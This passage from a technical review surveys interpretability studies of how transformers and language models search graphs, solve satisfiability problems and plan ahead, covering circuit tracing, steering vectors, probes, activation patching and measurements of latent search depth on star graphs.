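*Circuit tracing* is another way to recover a procedure. Researchers replace the small network inside each layer with a *transcoder*, which is trained to use only a few active features at a time, and then calculate how much each feature contributes to the answer. Dai, Lo and colleagues used this method in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) to study five-layer transformers trained on paths and on finding small patterns such as triangles.

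In the main example, the correct path is 4→5→7 and the network is about to write 5. The trace shows it merging the edges 4–5 and 5–7, which share that node. The network gathered relevant edges mostly in layers 1 and 2 on graphs with a density of 0.4, and mainly in layer 3 on graphs with a density of 0.6.

*GraphGhost* (2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, traced a five-layer network that found 98% of paths correctly. It describes the network as predicting node 5 because a signal for the edge 4–5 reaches the last token. According to the paper, the network works through associations between tokens, without an explicit logical structure, whereas humans retrieve relations, check that they connect and assemble a shortest path.

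The example alone can't support that contrast. On a three-node path, joining two edges at their shared node completes the search, and path merging would begin the same way. A longer path would show whether the merged edges then combine with others. *GraphGhost* also warns that circuit tracing can miss real connections or add false ones.

Dai and colleagues have better evidence that their networks relied partly on memory. Their training examples were all parts of one full graph. Given only a node's number, a trained network listed that node's neighbours in the full graph with few errors. When the full graph had 50 nodes, more of the network's paths used edges from the full graph than edges from the part it had been given. Saparov and colleagues avoided this shortcut by making a new graph with random node numbers for each example.

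### Satisfiability, and when to accept an explanation

*2-SAT* is the version of satisfiability in which each condition, called a clause, has two parts, at least one of which must be true. For example, the clauses "*a* or *b*" and "*b* or not *c*" are both satisfied when *a* is true and *b* and *c* are false. A fast exact algorithm is known for 2-SAT but not for 3-SAT.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables are satisfiable. It classified 99.76% of new formulas correctly. The first layer acts as a parser. The second part of each clause attends to the first part and stores the whole clause in one hidden state. In the second layer, only 34 of the 512 neurons have a noticeable effect on the answer. Each tends to be active when particular assignments of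 true and false to the variables satisfy the formula, and if any of them is strongly active, the network answers "satisfiable".

The network thus tries the possible assignments in parallel. Five variables have only 2⁵ = 32 assignments, about as many as the network has active neurons, but 20 variables would have more than a million. The network learned a procedure that is correct for the size it trained on but could not scale, even though a fast method for the problem exists.

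Palumbo and colleagues also proposed criteria for judging such an explanation. They split the network into parts and matched each part to a step of the explanation. One translation turns hidden states into symbols, such as a list of clauses, and another turns symbols back into hidden states. Their four criteria, which they call axioms, are as follows:

| Axiom | What has to agree |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's translated state after a part, and the explanation run from the beginning to that point |
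| Component equivalence | The same state, and the explanation's step applied to the network's own previous state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's answer before and after the explanation replaces everything up to that point |
| Component replaceability | The network's answer before and after the explanation replaces that part alone |

Checking each part alone is not enough, because small errors can accumulate over several steps. For each criterion the researchers estimated an upper limit on how often it fails. They tested two explanations of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, a neuron is active if any assignment from a certain set satisfies the formula. In the more flexible one, satisfying some assignments can also make a neuron less active. For the parser and for the neurons, the prefix and component versions gave the same results:

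| Part explained | Internal state wrong | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | less than 0.01% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, simple explanation | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Neurons, flexible explanation | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple explanation preserves the network's answers better but describes its neurons less accurately, where a state counts as wrong if the explanation is wrong about any of the 34 neurons. Agreement on answers therefore can't establish which account of the internal steps is right, which is another reason for caution about Spectral Line Navigation's 99.32% score.

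The translation back into hidden states also helped the explanations. The researchers had to set active neurons above the threshold for counting as active. Without this boost, the flexible explanation changed 24.9% of answers and the simple one changed 13.5%. They regard the four axioms as necessary for a valid explanation, but perhaps not sufficient.

Causal scrubbing covers only part of this list. Like the last two axioms, it tests whether the answer stays the same after a replacement, but it does not directly compare the internal state with the one the explanation predicts. Brinkmann and colleagues used probes to make part of this comparison.

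### What a transformer can represent and what training can find

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026), Ma and Sojoudi proved two results about depth-first search and checked the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

The first result concerns what a transformer can represent. For every *k* ≥ 3, some setting of the weights makes a *k*-layer transformer search with a lookahead of

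$$1+2^{\,k-3}.$$

Before each move, this network checks whether any unvisited next node leads to the goal within 2^(*k*−3) steps. If one does, it moves to that node, and otherwise it continues an ordinary depth-first search, writing out each move.

For *k* = 6, the first layer records the edges and the second gathers each node's neighbours, which gives a range of one step. Layers 3, 4 and 5 double the range to 2, 4 and 8, and layer 6 chooses the move. The range is measured from the next node, so the lookahead from the current node is 1 + 8 = 9. A ten-layer network would have a lookahead of 129. The doubling works much like path merging, but in this construction the first two layers and the last do other tasks.

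The proof gives the weights explicitly and does not show that training would find them. It assumes hidden states whose length grows in proportion to the number of nodes, special position signals, and attention in both directions, which language models lack. A longer lookahead may not make the search much faster overall, because the network checks whether the goal is within range but does not look for the shortest route.

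The second result does concern learning, but for a two-layer network without this extended lookahead. Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer and part of the second, and trained only the weights that determine the second layer's attention. The training examples were renumbered copies of a single graph, with a search written out step by step. They proved that training from suitable small starting weights leads to a network that can carry out depth-first search on any graph with the same number of nodes. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the trained network chose valid moves in all 64,325 tested search states from 300 random graphs.

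Earlier theory covered easier cases. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* proved that one-layer transformers can learn to write out paths in trees, where there is only one path to find. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a single layer is inefficient for depth-first search on general graphs. On dense graphs, the information that the layer must pass to one token grows with the square of the number of nodes. With two layers, it grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes.

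The difficulty that Saparov and colleagues had with larger graphs is therefore more likely due to training than to a limit on what transformers can represent. But the new theorem does not provide a fix, since it relies on a prepared first layer and carefully chosen examples. Ma and Sojoudi leave training the whole network on a broader range of graphs to future work.

### From tiny networks to large language models

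None of these procedures has an established counterpart in a large pretrained model. The tiny networks read one token per node, and the one that climbs trees has different tokens for a node at the start and at the end of an edge. A language model may first have to assemble a node's name from several tokens, such as the name of a city in a routing problem. It also has many attention heads per layer, which can share a task or duplicate each other.

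The method that found path merging would need far more computation on a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. With 128 input tokens, a six-layer network with one head per layer has 98,304 attention weights to examine. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it would have about 16.8 million. The method has to explain the important ones by changing one input feature at a time.

The tiny networks also differed in their graphs, depths, training examples and learned procedures, so they don't yield a single prediction to test. Most of the procedures, however, work on many parts of the problem at once and keep intermediate results on tokens spread across the prompt. Eberle and colleagues' test for textbook search algorithms in Llama would have missed such a procedure.

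Some of the building blocks occur in pretrained models. The first-layer head that assembles edges in the tree network resembles the previous-token heads that Arditi studied in Llama, and deduction heads are closely related to induction heads. These heads are evidence that a large model could build a similar procedure, but they are useful for many other tasks, so their presence does not show that it has.

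Circuit tracing has so far given less specific results on larger models. *GraphGhost* also traced Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics and science questions. Silencing the model's state for the word "the" at layer 20 made it switch from English to Chinese mid-answer. Silencing its state for a full stop at layer 25 corrected its reasoning on an arithmetic problem. These interventions show that the traced states affect the model's output, but they don't reveal a procedure that could be written as a program.

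Ordinary text is also a poor substitute for training on balanced graphs. Most questions about routes or chains of facts probably need only a step or two of lookahead, as in the naive distribution, and often contain clues that make a search unnecessary. If the results from tiny networks carry over, a pretrained model would learn a shallow search or a shortcut from such text, and would need many examples where shortcuts fail to learn a deeper search.

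## Steering and patching tests in large language models

Researchers have not reconstructed a search procedure in a large pretrained model, but steering and patching can still test whether such a model uses the information a probe finds in its activations.

### Turning written steps into vectors

Lippl, McGee and colleagues (*AlgoTrace*, 2026) tried to make a model carry out a chosen step of an algorithm by adding a vector to its hidden states. They worked mainly with Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained further to write long chains of thought. The models solved travelling salesman and 3-SAT problems, looked for the shortest path in trees of 7 to 127 nodes, and answered questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

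The researchers ran written solutions through Phi-4 and saved the hidden state of every token at layer 17 of 40. They sorted these states into 50 clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the cluster with the nearest mean. To label each cluster, they gave GPT-4o 50 of its tokens, each with the 15 tokens before and after it, and asked for a short label. One cluster was active where the model picked the nearest unvisited city, and another where it was about to add up the length of a tour. On the travelling salesman problem, 8 of the 46 labelled clusters reflected only language or notation, such as punctuation and city names.

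To turn a cluster *c* into a vector, the researchers used 35 of Phi-4's 1,600 attention heads, chosen for their effect on simple word tasks such as giving antonyms. They averaged what each head *m* added to the hidden state over all tokens in the cluster, written $\bar z_m(c)$, and then averaged over the heads. They injected the result at layer ℓ for each token *t* that the model went on to write:

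$$v_c=\frac{1}{35}\sum_{m}\bar z_m(c),\qquad \tilde h_{\ell,t}=h_{\ell,t}+\alpha\,v_c ,$$

where α sets the strength. A negative α subtracts the vector, and subtracting the one for computing distances made Phi-4 less likely to compute a distance.

Each operation had a marker that software could count in the text. The table shows how the matching vector changed the marker's count, relative to the same model without injection. "Best setting" is the most favourable combination of layer and strength. "Beyond word boost" subtracts the best effect of adding the vector after the last layer, where it can only make particular words more likely. "Fixed setting" is always layer 17 and strength 1.25.

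| Operation | Marker | Best setting | Beyond word boost | Fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the nearest city | Share of tours that follow the nearest-neighbour rule | +56.1% | +33.2% | +0.7% |
| Generate a path | Number of different valid tours | +143.9% | +73.9% | +58.4% |
| Compute a distance | Position of the first sum of distances | −86.5% | −44.8% | −85.9% |
| Give the final answer | Position of the answer tag | −81.5% | −63.5% | −60.5% |
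| Verify | Number of verification words | +706.5% | +516.3% | −26.1% |
| Compare | Number of comparison words | +1,103.7% | +1,059.8% | +30.5% |

For the two positions, a negative number means that the step came earlier.

At the best settings, every marker responded most to the vector for its own operation. But picking the best of many settings makes any effect look larger, and results at the fixed setting are more mixed. Lippl and colleagues say that only the nearest-neighbour vector fails at the fixed setting, and that it works better in earlier layers. However, the verification vector also failed, since it reduced the number of verification words. The controls also don't include random directions of the same strength, although comparing the six vectors with one another partly makes up for this.

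Some of the vectors' effects may come from making certain words more likely. To test this, the researchers built a substitute for each vector that matched it only on the 100 words it favoured most. The substitute for the comparison vector produced even more comparison words than the original, so those words are weak evidence of an algorithm. With the substitute for the nearest-neighbour vector, the effect fell from 56.1% to 21.1%, which suggests that most of the original effect did not come from favouring certain words.

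### Transfer between tasks

The most selective result came from very simple vectors. The researchers extracted one vector from a task of naming the first node of a short path and another from naming the last, then injected them into Phi-4 just after it had written a candidate tour. The first-node vector made the model mention the tour's first city more often (*p* < 10⁻⁶), but the last-node vector did not (*p* = 0.74). The reverse held for the last city.

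Injecting any of four vectors from competition mathematics (solving equations, verification, planning the final answer and spatial reasoning) also led Phi-4 to write more tours and a larger share of nearest-neighbour tours. All eight effects were statistically significant, but those on the nearest-neighbour share were small, between 2.8% and 6.2%. Since four quite different vectors had the same effects, they could all be pushing the model towards longer deliberation, or almost any injection of this size could have these effects.

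Adding two vectors sometimes combined their operations. One vector came from the task of naming the end of a path, and the other from naming the node with the higher reward. Their sum let Llama-3-8B find the end node with the highest reward almost as well without worked examples as with them. This worked in some of the other models but not all.

### The nearest-neighbour habit

Lippl and colleagues also compared the tours that the two models wrote. Phi-4-Reasoning tended to start with the nearest-neighbour tour from city 0 and then edit it to shorten it. On small maps, Phi-4 usually either tried to list every possible tour or wrote down a guess without revising it. Phi-4 used the nearest-neighbour rule more often as the maps grew, but it was still much less likely than Phi-4-Reasoning to start with it.

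One of their prompts gives the distances between six cities. The nearest-neighbour rule produces the tour 0–5–4–1–3–2–0, with a length of 195, and no tour is shorter. A model that answers with this first attempt gets the instance right without comparing any tours. Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy was strongly related to how many edits separate the nearest-neighbour tour from the best one, even among maps with the same number of cities. In the earlier four-town example, the rule fails from every starting point, so success would depend on editing the first tour.

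### Steering what a model writes

One objection to *AlgoTrace* is that it shows control over the steps a model writes, which is different from showing that the model solves the problem in its hidden states. The clusters come from written solutions, and all six markers count features of the text, which the model can read back as it writes. The experiments also don't show that steering improved the solutions, because no marker measures the length of the final tour and the outputs stopped after about 500 tokens, often before the model had given a full answer.

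The objection holds for whole tours, but Phi-4 does appear to do some smaller computations without writing them out. Even the nearest-neighbour rule requires comparing distances at each step, and Phi-4 sometimes wrote nearest-neighbour tours without spelling out the comparisons. A vector that makes these tours more common therefore seems to trigger a small computation as well as a way of phrasing things.

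A stricter test would require predicting exactly what the model writes next. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied such a test to the carry in written-out addition. The researchers swapped internal states between problems that differed in the carry into one column, chosen so that only that column's digit should change. A method that learns which part of the state to swap produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases for a model after supervised fine-tuning, and in 8 of 64 after its full post-training. The result would have looked better if any change in the output had counted as a success. The *AlgoTrace* markers fall between the standards of exact prediction and any change.

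### Knowing the better move and making another

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for information that a model holds but does not act on. They had two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b navigate five-by-five grids with obstacles. At each step the model could observe only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt listed all its earlier observations. Within the limit of 24 moves, the smaller Qwen model reached the goal on 13% of maps, gpt-oss on 55% and the larger Qwen model on 58%. All three often went back and forth between the same cells.

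The researchers defined the value of a move *a* as

$$V(s,a)=-d(s_a,g),$$

where *s*ₐ is the position after the move, *g* is the goal, and *d* is the length of the shortest path on the map known so far, counting unseen cells as free. A linear probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, and predicted the value of all four moves. The table compares the probe's favourite with the move that the model preferred.

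| Model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

A similar but smaller gap appeared on a simulated shopping site, where the probe had to identify which of two products was better to click. The probe was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of cases, while the reverse was true in 8% to 13%.

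Some gap between the probe and the model is to be expected, because the researchers trained only the probe on the right answers. The probe might also compute some of the values itself. The hidden state held the information needed for this, since a second probe recovered the known map from it, with all 25 cells correct in 72% to 80% of cases. However, the value probe still ranked the moves well when the shortest path went around an obstacle, where plain distance to the goal gives the wrong order. The study lacks a comparison probe trained directly on the map, position and goal, without a language model. Such a probe might also do well on a grid this small.

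Luo and colleagues then tried to make the models act on the values by pushing the hidden state along the probe's directions, but the effects were limited and inconsistent. Taufeeque and colleagues found something similar in their Sokoban network, which followed edits along a probe's direction less than half as often as it followed edits to the numbers that held the plan.

A second kind of edit, which they call *Natural Value Transport*, worked better. They took pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was an obstacle in one prompt and free in the other. For each pair *i* they recorded how much the hidden state changed, Δ*h*ᵢ, and how much the decoded values changed, Δ*v*ᵢ. They then fitted a matrix *B* that minimises

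$$\sum_i\lVert \Delta h_i-B\,\Delta v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert B\rVert^2 .$$

To make a move more attractive, one steering experiment added α*B*δ*v* to the hidden state, where δ*v* is a chosen change in values. In the later layers, this shifted all three models towards the move that the probe favoured. Random directions of the same size did not do so consistently, nor did versions of the edit with shuffled entries or training pairs.

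In a final test, the probe chose a move at each step and the edit pushed the model towards it. On 100 new maps, successes rose from 14 to 30 for the smaller Qwen model, from 58 to 64 for gpt-oss, and from 59 to 68 for the larger Qwen model. Part of the gain may have come from a safeguard in the software, which replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's best valid move.

It is less clear that the edit made the models use their own values. When a cell turns into an obstacle, a model's hidden states change in many ways, including a shift toward a different move. An edit copied from such changes may push the choice directly, especially in the late layers, where it worked best. The experiment shows that the hidden states contain enough information for a trained probe to steer the models, but it is weaker evidence that the models had evaluated the moves and then ignored the result.

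*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives a simpler and clearer case of unused information, in language models trained by reinforcement learning on a board game. A probe could always decode whose turn it was from the hidden states, but steering along the direction that separated the two players' turns did not by itself determine the move.

### Rhymes as a test of method

Writing rhymes is a convenient way to test the method, although it is not a combinatorial problem. The first line of a couplet fixes the sound the second must end on, and a researcher can check the result with a pronouncing dictionary. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families opening lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright". They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word the model would write about eight tokens later.

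The state at the line break before the second line predicted that word much better than the states just after the break. This advantage grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

The researchers then used activation patching. They ran each model on two versions of a line with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the states of one token from the second run into the first. They counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". The table shows some of the results from copying that token's states at every layer.

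| Model | Rhyming word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models that relied on the information at the line break. Around layer 30, control of the rhyme shifted from the rhyming word to the line break, and five attention heads were responsible for most of this shift. Steering with average differences between rhymes, which used far more examples, gave the same result for the largest model in each family. The patching used only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference from the other models is too large to be due to sampling chance.

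The other models did use the rhyme, but they attended back to the rhyming word each time, and the copy at the line break had no effect. A probe on the last token of a list of cities could mislead in the same way. It might find the nearest city or the total distance there while the model relies on the list itself. Patching the rhyming word is also weak evidence about planning, because it is close to editing the prompt.

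### Deep search in the text, shallow choices

Planning in a written chain of thought is easier to see than planning in hidden states, but in both cases researchers must ask whether the model uses the plan. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns, where players may place a piece in any empty cell. They ran a tournament of 27 models and analysed the 14 whose full reasoning they could read, mostly open-weight models from 2025. They used GPT-5 to convert 9,696 chains of thought into *search trees*, which list each move the model considered, the replies it expected, its answers to those replies, and so on. For 140 traces that a person had also transcribed, 75% of GPT-5's trees matched the person's exactly, and most of the others differed only slightly.

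The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.8 moves, compared with 4 to 6 in earlier estimates for human players, although those estimates came from a different method. Models that considered more first moves won more games, and looking further ahead made no measurable difference once the analysis accounted for this.

They then asked which part of a tree best predicts the move that a model plays. A simple formula *h* scored each position by features such as the number of unblocked pairs and threes. In one version, called the *full-tree model*, each first move gets its score from the ends of its branches, assuming that both sides choose their best option. In the *myopic model*, each first move gets the score of the position right after it. A third version mixes the two. For a position where the opponent moves next,

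$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\min_{s'}V(s'),$$

where *s*′ runs over the positions after the replies that the model considered. Setting γ to 0 gives the myopic model and setting it to 1 gives the full-tree model.

Suppose move A leads to a position worth 3, but the model has noticed a reply that reduces it to −5. Move B leads to a position worth 1, and the best reply reduces it to 0. A player who uses the whole tree chooses B, and a myopic player chooses A. The myopic model fitted every language model's choices better than the full-tree model did. It alone was right on 1,236 turns, while the full-tree model alone was right on 512. The best value of γ was close to zero for all the language models.

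To test causality, Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the chains of thought of three models and made each model choose a move again immediately. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the decision, and removing only these changed at most 2.1% of moves. They then also removed every paragraph about one candidate move, and put some of them back. The table shows how often each model changed its move.

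| Text about the candidate | Candidate the model had chosen | Most-discussed other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Paragraphs on the move itself put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Paragraphs on the opponent's replies also put back | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing the discussion of the chosen move often changed the choice, so the reasoning mattered, but the paragraphs about replies added almost nothing. But the test can't show that the lookahead was useless when the model wrote it. A paragraph that names only the move can also judge it, for example as strong, and the model may have reached that judgement by considering the replies. Once the judgement is written down, the model no longer needs the steps that led to it. A better test would stop the model from looking ahead and check whether its judgements changed.

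The first row also partly supports silent evaluation. In 40% to 68% of cases, the model picked the same move again even with all its discussion of that move removed. It must have found the move from the board or from its opening remarks about threats.

### The case for planning

Most of these results are compatible with the view that language models plan. Chen and colleagues found that models that searched more tended to win more, and that gpt-oss-120b played better when set to reason longer. Their conclusion about depth also depends somewhat on the scoring formula. With a more general set of features, 10 of 13 models still gave no weight to deeper positions, but the weight (γ) was 0.21 and 0.44 for two settings of gpt-oss-120b and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking.

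A failed intervention is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may get the same information from somewhere else, as most of Ma and Rui's models did with the rhyme. The model could also use states that no probe has found yet to compare routes.

The best positive evidence is that planning becomes easier to detect in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning strictly. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (*forward planning*) and shape the words before it so that it fits (*backward planning*). A tour needs backward planning because the right first stop depends on later stops.

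The simplest test uses sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" follows it. Of five Qwen3 models, the two smallest (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) always chose "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

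Transcoder features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is". Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where the model had correctly predicted it. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had been wrong, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features did not help. The smaller models thus seem to have a weak form of the same mechanism, not strong enough to make "an" more likely than the more common "a".

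The models planned only a short way ahead. When the researchers steered them from one rhyme to another at the end of a couplet's first line, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models ended the second line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But the words leading up to the rhyme suited the new ending no better than the original words did. In ordinary prose, steering larger models towards a word more often produced a short phrase to fit it, such as "in the night".

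This trend covers one family and stops at 14 billion parameters, well below the size of leading models, so those models may plan much more strongly. Size does not guarantee this, however, because Llama-3.1-70B did not use the rhyme at the line break and the smaller Gemma-3-27B did. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan, since it supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a". They expect more pressure from reinforcement learning, where a model must continue from its own earlier outputs. The board-game experiments in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* have not so far supported this idea. Reinforcement learning changed which features dominated the hidden states, but it did not make the more complex properties of the game easier to decode.

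## How far language models search without writing out the steps

To measure how long a search a language model can do without writing out steps, researchers ask for the answer immediately and make the problem deeper until the model fails. Steering and patching test whether the model uses a particular hidden state, but they don't measure this limit.

The depth at which a model fails helps researchers judge probe results. Suppose a model does no better than chance at picking the right branch of a star graph once the goal is six steps away, but a probe on its hidden states picks it reliably. The model may hold the answer without using it, as Luo and colleagues suspected of the models that walked through their grids. But training adjusts a model to use whatever in its hidden states improves its answers, so the model should quickly learn to use an answer that can be computed as a weighted sum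 of them. If training on such graphs doesn't help, the probe probably did part of the search itself or found a clue that the researchers had overlooked.

### Early failures

Bachmann and Nagarajan reported in 2024 that models trained in the usual way, by next-token prediction, failed completely on star graphs. The models had to write the whole path from the centre to the goal. They learned a shortcut called the Clever Hans cheat, which leaves the choice of branch to chance, instead of learning to search back from the goal.

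*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) explains why training gets stuck there. Once a model has fully learned the cheat, learning to choose the right branch is at least as hard as learning parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A model that ignores even one digit of the string can only guess, so a partly correct method does no better than chance. Star graphs have a similar property. In the earlier example, a model that traces the path back only from 8 to 1 still has to guess among all three branches.

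*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found the same weakness on four sizes of star graph, with three or five branches. On the largest graphs, the only model to reach perfect accuracy was also trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens. The failure therefore depends at least partly on the training objective.

### Training on one depth at a time

Xu and colleagues asked only for the first node after the centre, which made the cheat useless. They trained each model using only the final answer, on graphs of a single depth so that it could not learn a short search and then extend it. If a model succeeded on graphs three steps deep, they trained a fresh copy of the original on graphs four steps deep, and so on until a copy failed.

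Their graphs had 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 branches. Guessing is right half the time with two branches but only a tenth of the time with ten, so the researchers converted the accuracy on *k* branches into a *skill* score:

$$\text{skill}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/k}{1-1/k}.$$

Perfect answers give a skill of 1 and guessing gives 0. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.40 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

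A score counted as evidence of search only if guessing would reach it at most once in 100,000 tests. On 100 test graphs with ten branches, guessing gets about 10 right and the threshold is 26, a skill of (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.178. With two branches, the threshold is 72 out of 100, a skill of 0.44. The two GPT models were tested on only 100 graphs per setting, to save money. The other models were tested on 2,048, so an accuracy of about 13% is enough with ten branches.

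A model's *latent planning capacity* is the greatest depth at which it passes this threshold for at least one number of branches. A model with a capacity of seven detectably searches seven steps ahead, but it may still get many graphs of that depth wrong.

### From three steps to seven

The smallest model was an eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from random weights. The researchers also trained four pretrained Qwen models and GPT-4o. The table shows for how many of the five branch numbers each model learned the task.

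| Model | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 4 | 0 | not tried | not tried |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0 | not tried | not tried |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5 | 5 | 0 | not tried |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 4 | 0 | not tried |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Next-token training can teach even a tiny network to search three steps, contrary to an earlier report of complete failure. GPT-4o managed only two more.

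Models either learned the task, with a skill of at least 0.96, or had a skill close to zero. The small transformer's learning curves show why. It first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing among the branches. Then its accuracy on new graphs either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at that level while it memorised the training graphs. With ten branches it didn't complete even the first stage. Versions with up to 32 layers, eight attention heads or hidden states of 512 numbers did no better at four steps.

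The size of the graph doesn't explain the failures. After training, GPT-4o failed on a 13-node graph with two branches of six nodes but succeeded on a 31-node graph with ten branches of three.

The ceilings in the table are inexact. At five steps, Qwen3-32B learned the task with four and five branches but not with two or three, and GPT-4o learned it with every number of branches except four. A search among fewer branches shouldn't be harder, so luck in training probably played a part. Whether Saparov and colleagues' small networks learned to search also depended on the random starting point of training. More training runs might therefore raise a ceiling by a step.

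The models also trained on very different amounts of data. GPT-4o trained on 100 graphs, the two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on 2,000 each, and some of Saparov and colleagues' networks on 236 million. Xu and colleagues accept that more examples might raise the depth limit, but they think it unlikely because performance fell so abruptly from one depth to the next and because more data did not overcome the limit in the open models.

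OpenAI doesn't offer public fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so the researchers prompted it instead, with its hidden reasoning switched off. The table gives its average skill over the five branch numbers, with and without three solved examples in the prompt.

| Steps | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

With examples, GPT-5.4 passed the threshold at seven steps but failed at eight. Without examples, its official capacity is five steps. That figure understates its ability, because at six steps it scored above chance for all five branch numbers. With ten branches, it got 25 of 100 right, one short of the threshold.

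At four steps without examples, GPT-5.4 usually gets the answer right and GPT-4o usually doesn't, with average skill of 0.86 and 0.22 respectively. Xu and colleagues conclude that scale does little for this ability, since GPT-5.4's capacity without examples is only one step greater than GPT-4o's. But that comparison understates the improvement, because both models count as capable of four steps despite the difference in skill.

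### Signs of a search from the goal

To find out how the small transformer chose a branch, Xu and colleagues added up the last token's attention over all layers and calculated

$$\text{backtracking ratio}=\frac{\text{attention to edges on the path between goal and centre}}{\text{attention to all edges}}.$$

In the earlier star graph, three of the nine edges lie on that path, so a model that spread its attention evenly would have a ratio of 1/3. In general, evenly spread attention gives a ratio of 1/*k*.

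At four steps, where the transformer failed, the ratios for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, almost exactly 1/*k*, the value for attention spread evenly over *k* branches. At three steps, with three to five branches, the transformer succeeded and its ratio was well above 1/*k*. With four and five branches, attention also visibly moved from the goal in early layers to edges closer and closer to the centre in later layers.

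With two branches, the ratio stayed at about 1/2 even when the model succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may have followed one branch outwards and chosen the other if the goal wasn't there.

The high ratio alone would be weak evidence of a backward search, because a model that had already found the right branch by another method might also attend to it. The order of the layers is stronger evidence, but the researchers did not change any of these attention weights. The measure also covers only the last token, so it would miss anything computed at other tokens, such as the partial routes that Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network stored on commas.

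The fine-tuned language models' mistakes provide separate evidence. When Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were later nodes on the correct branch. In the earlier example, where the right answer is 5, this would be like answering 1. A model that starts at the goal and takes too few steps back would make this mistake, while one that guessed among the centre's neighbours would hardly ever make it. The models that had failed to learn a search didn't show the pattern. Such errors made up a smaller share of larger models' mistakes, which the researchers suspect is because larger models learn several methods at once.

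### Finding a search and carrying it out

Some models could search deeper than they had been trained to. After training on five-step graphs, Qwen3-32B still beat guessing at eight steps, although it had learned nothing when trained directly on six. GPT-4o also went beyond its training depth, reaching eight steps according to the paper's abstract and nine according to its detailed results.

Xu and colleagues distinguish the depth of search a network can carry out from the depth it can learn through training. A deeper search only repeats the same lookup more often, so a model that has learned five repetitions may manage a few more. But a model trained only on six-step graphs gets no credit until all six lookups work together.

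This distinction would also explain why Saparov and colleagues' small networks searched up to 20 steps ahead. Their training graphs mixed short and long searches, so the networks could learn the short ones first and build on them. Xu and colleagues did not train their own models on mixed depths, so their explanation relies on comparing two studies that differed in other ways, such as Saparov and colleagues' networks being able to attend to later tokens and having far more training examples.

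A further experiment partly supports this explanation. The researchers taught the small transformer to write the path backwards from the goal, then removed the written steps one at a time from the front. For the earlier graph, the target would shrink from "8 1 5" to "1 5" and finally to "5". After this training, the transformer answered almost perfectly without written steps on graphs with two branches at depths of up to six, twice as deep as before, so it could carry out a search that it had not learned from ordinary training. With three or more branches, it still failed beyond three steps.

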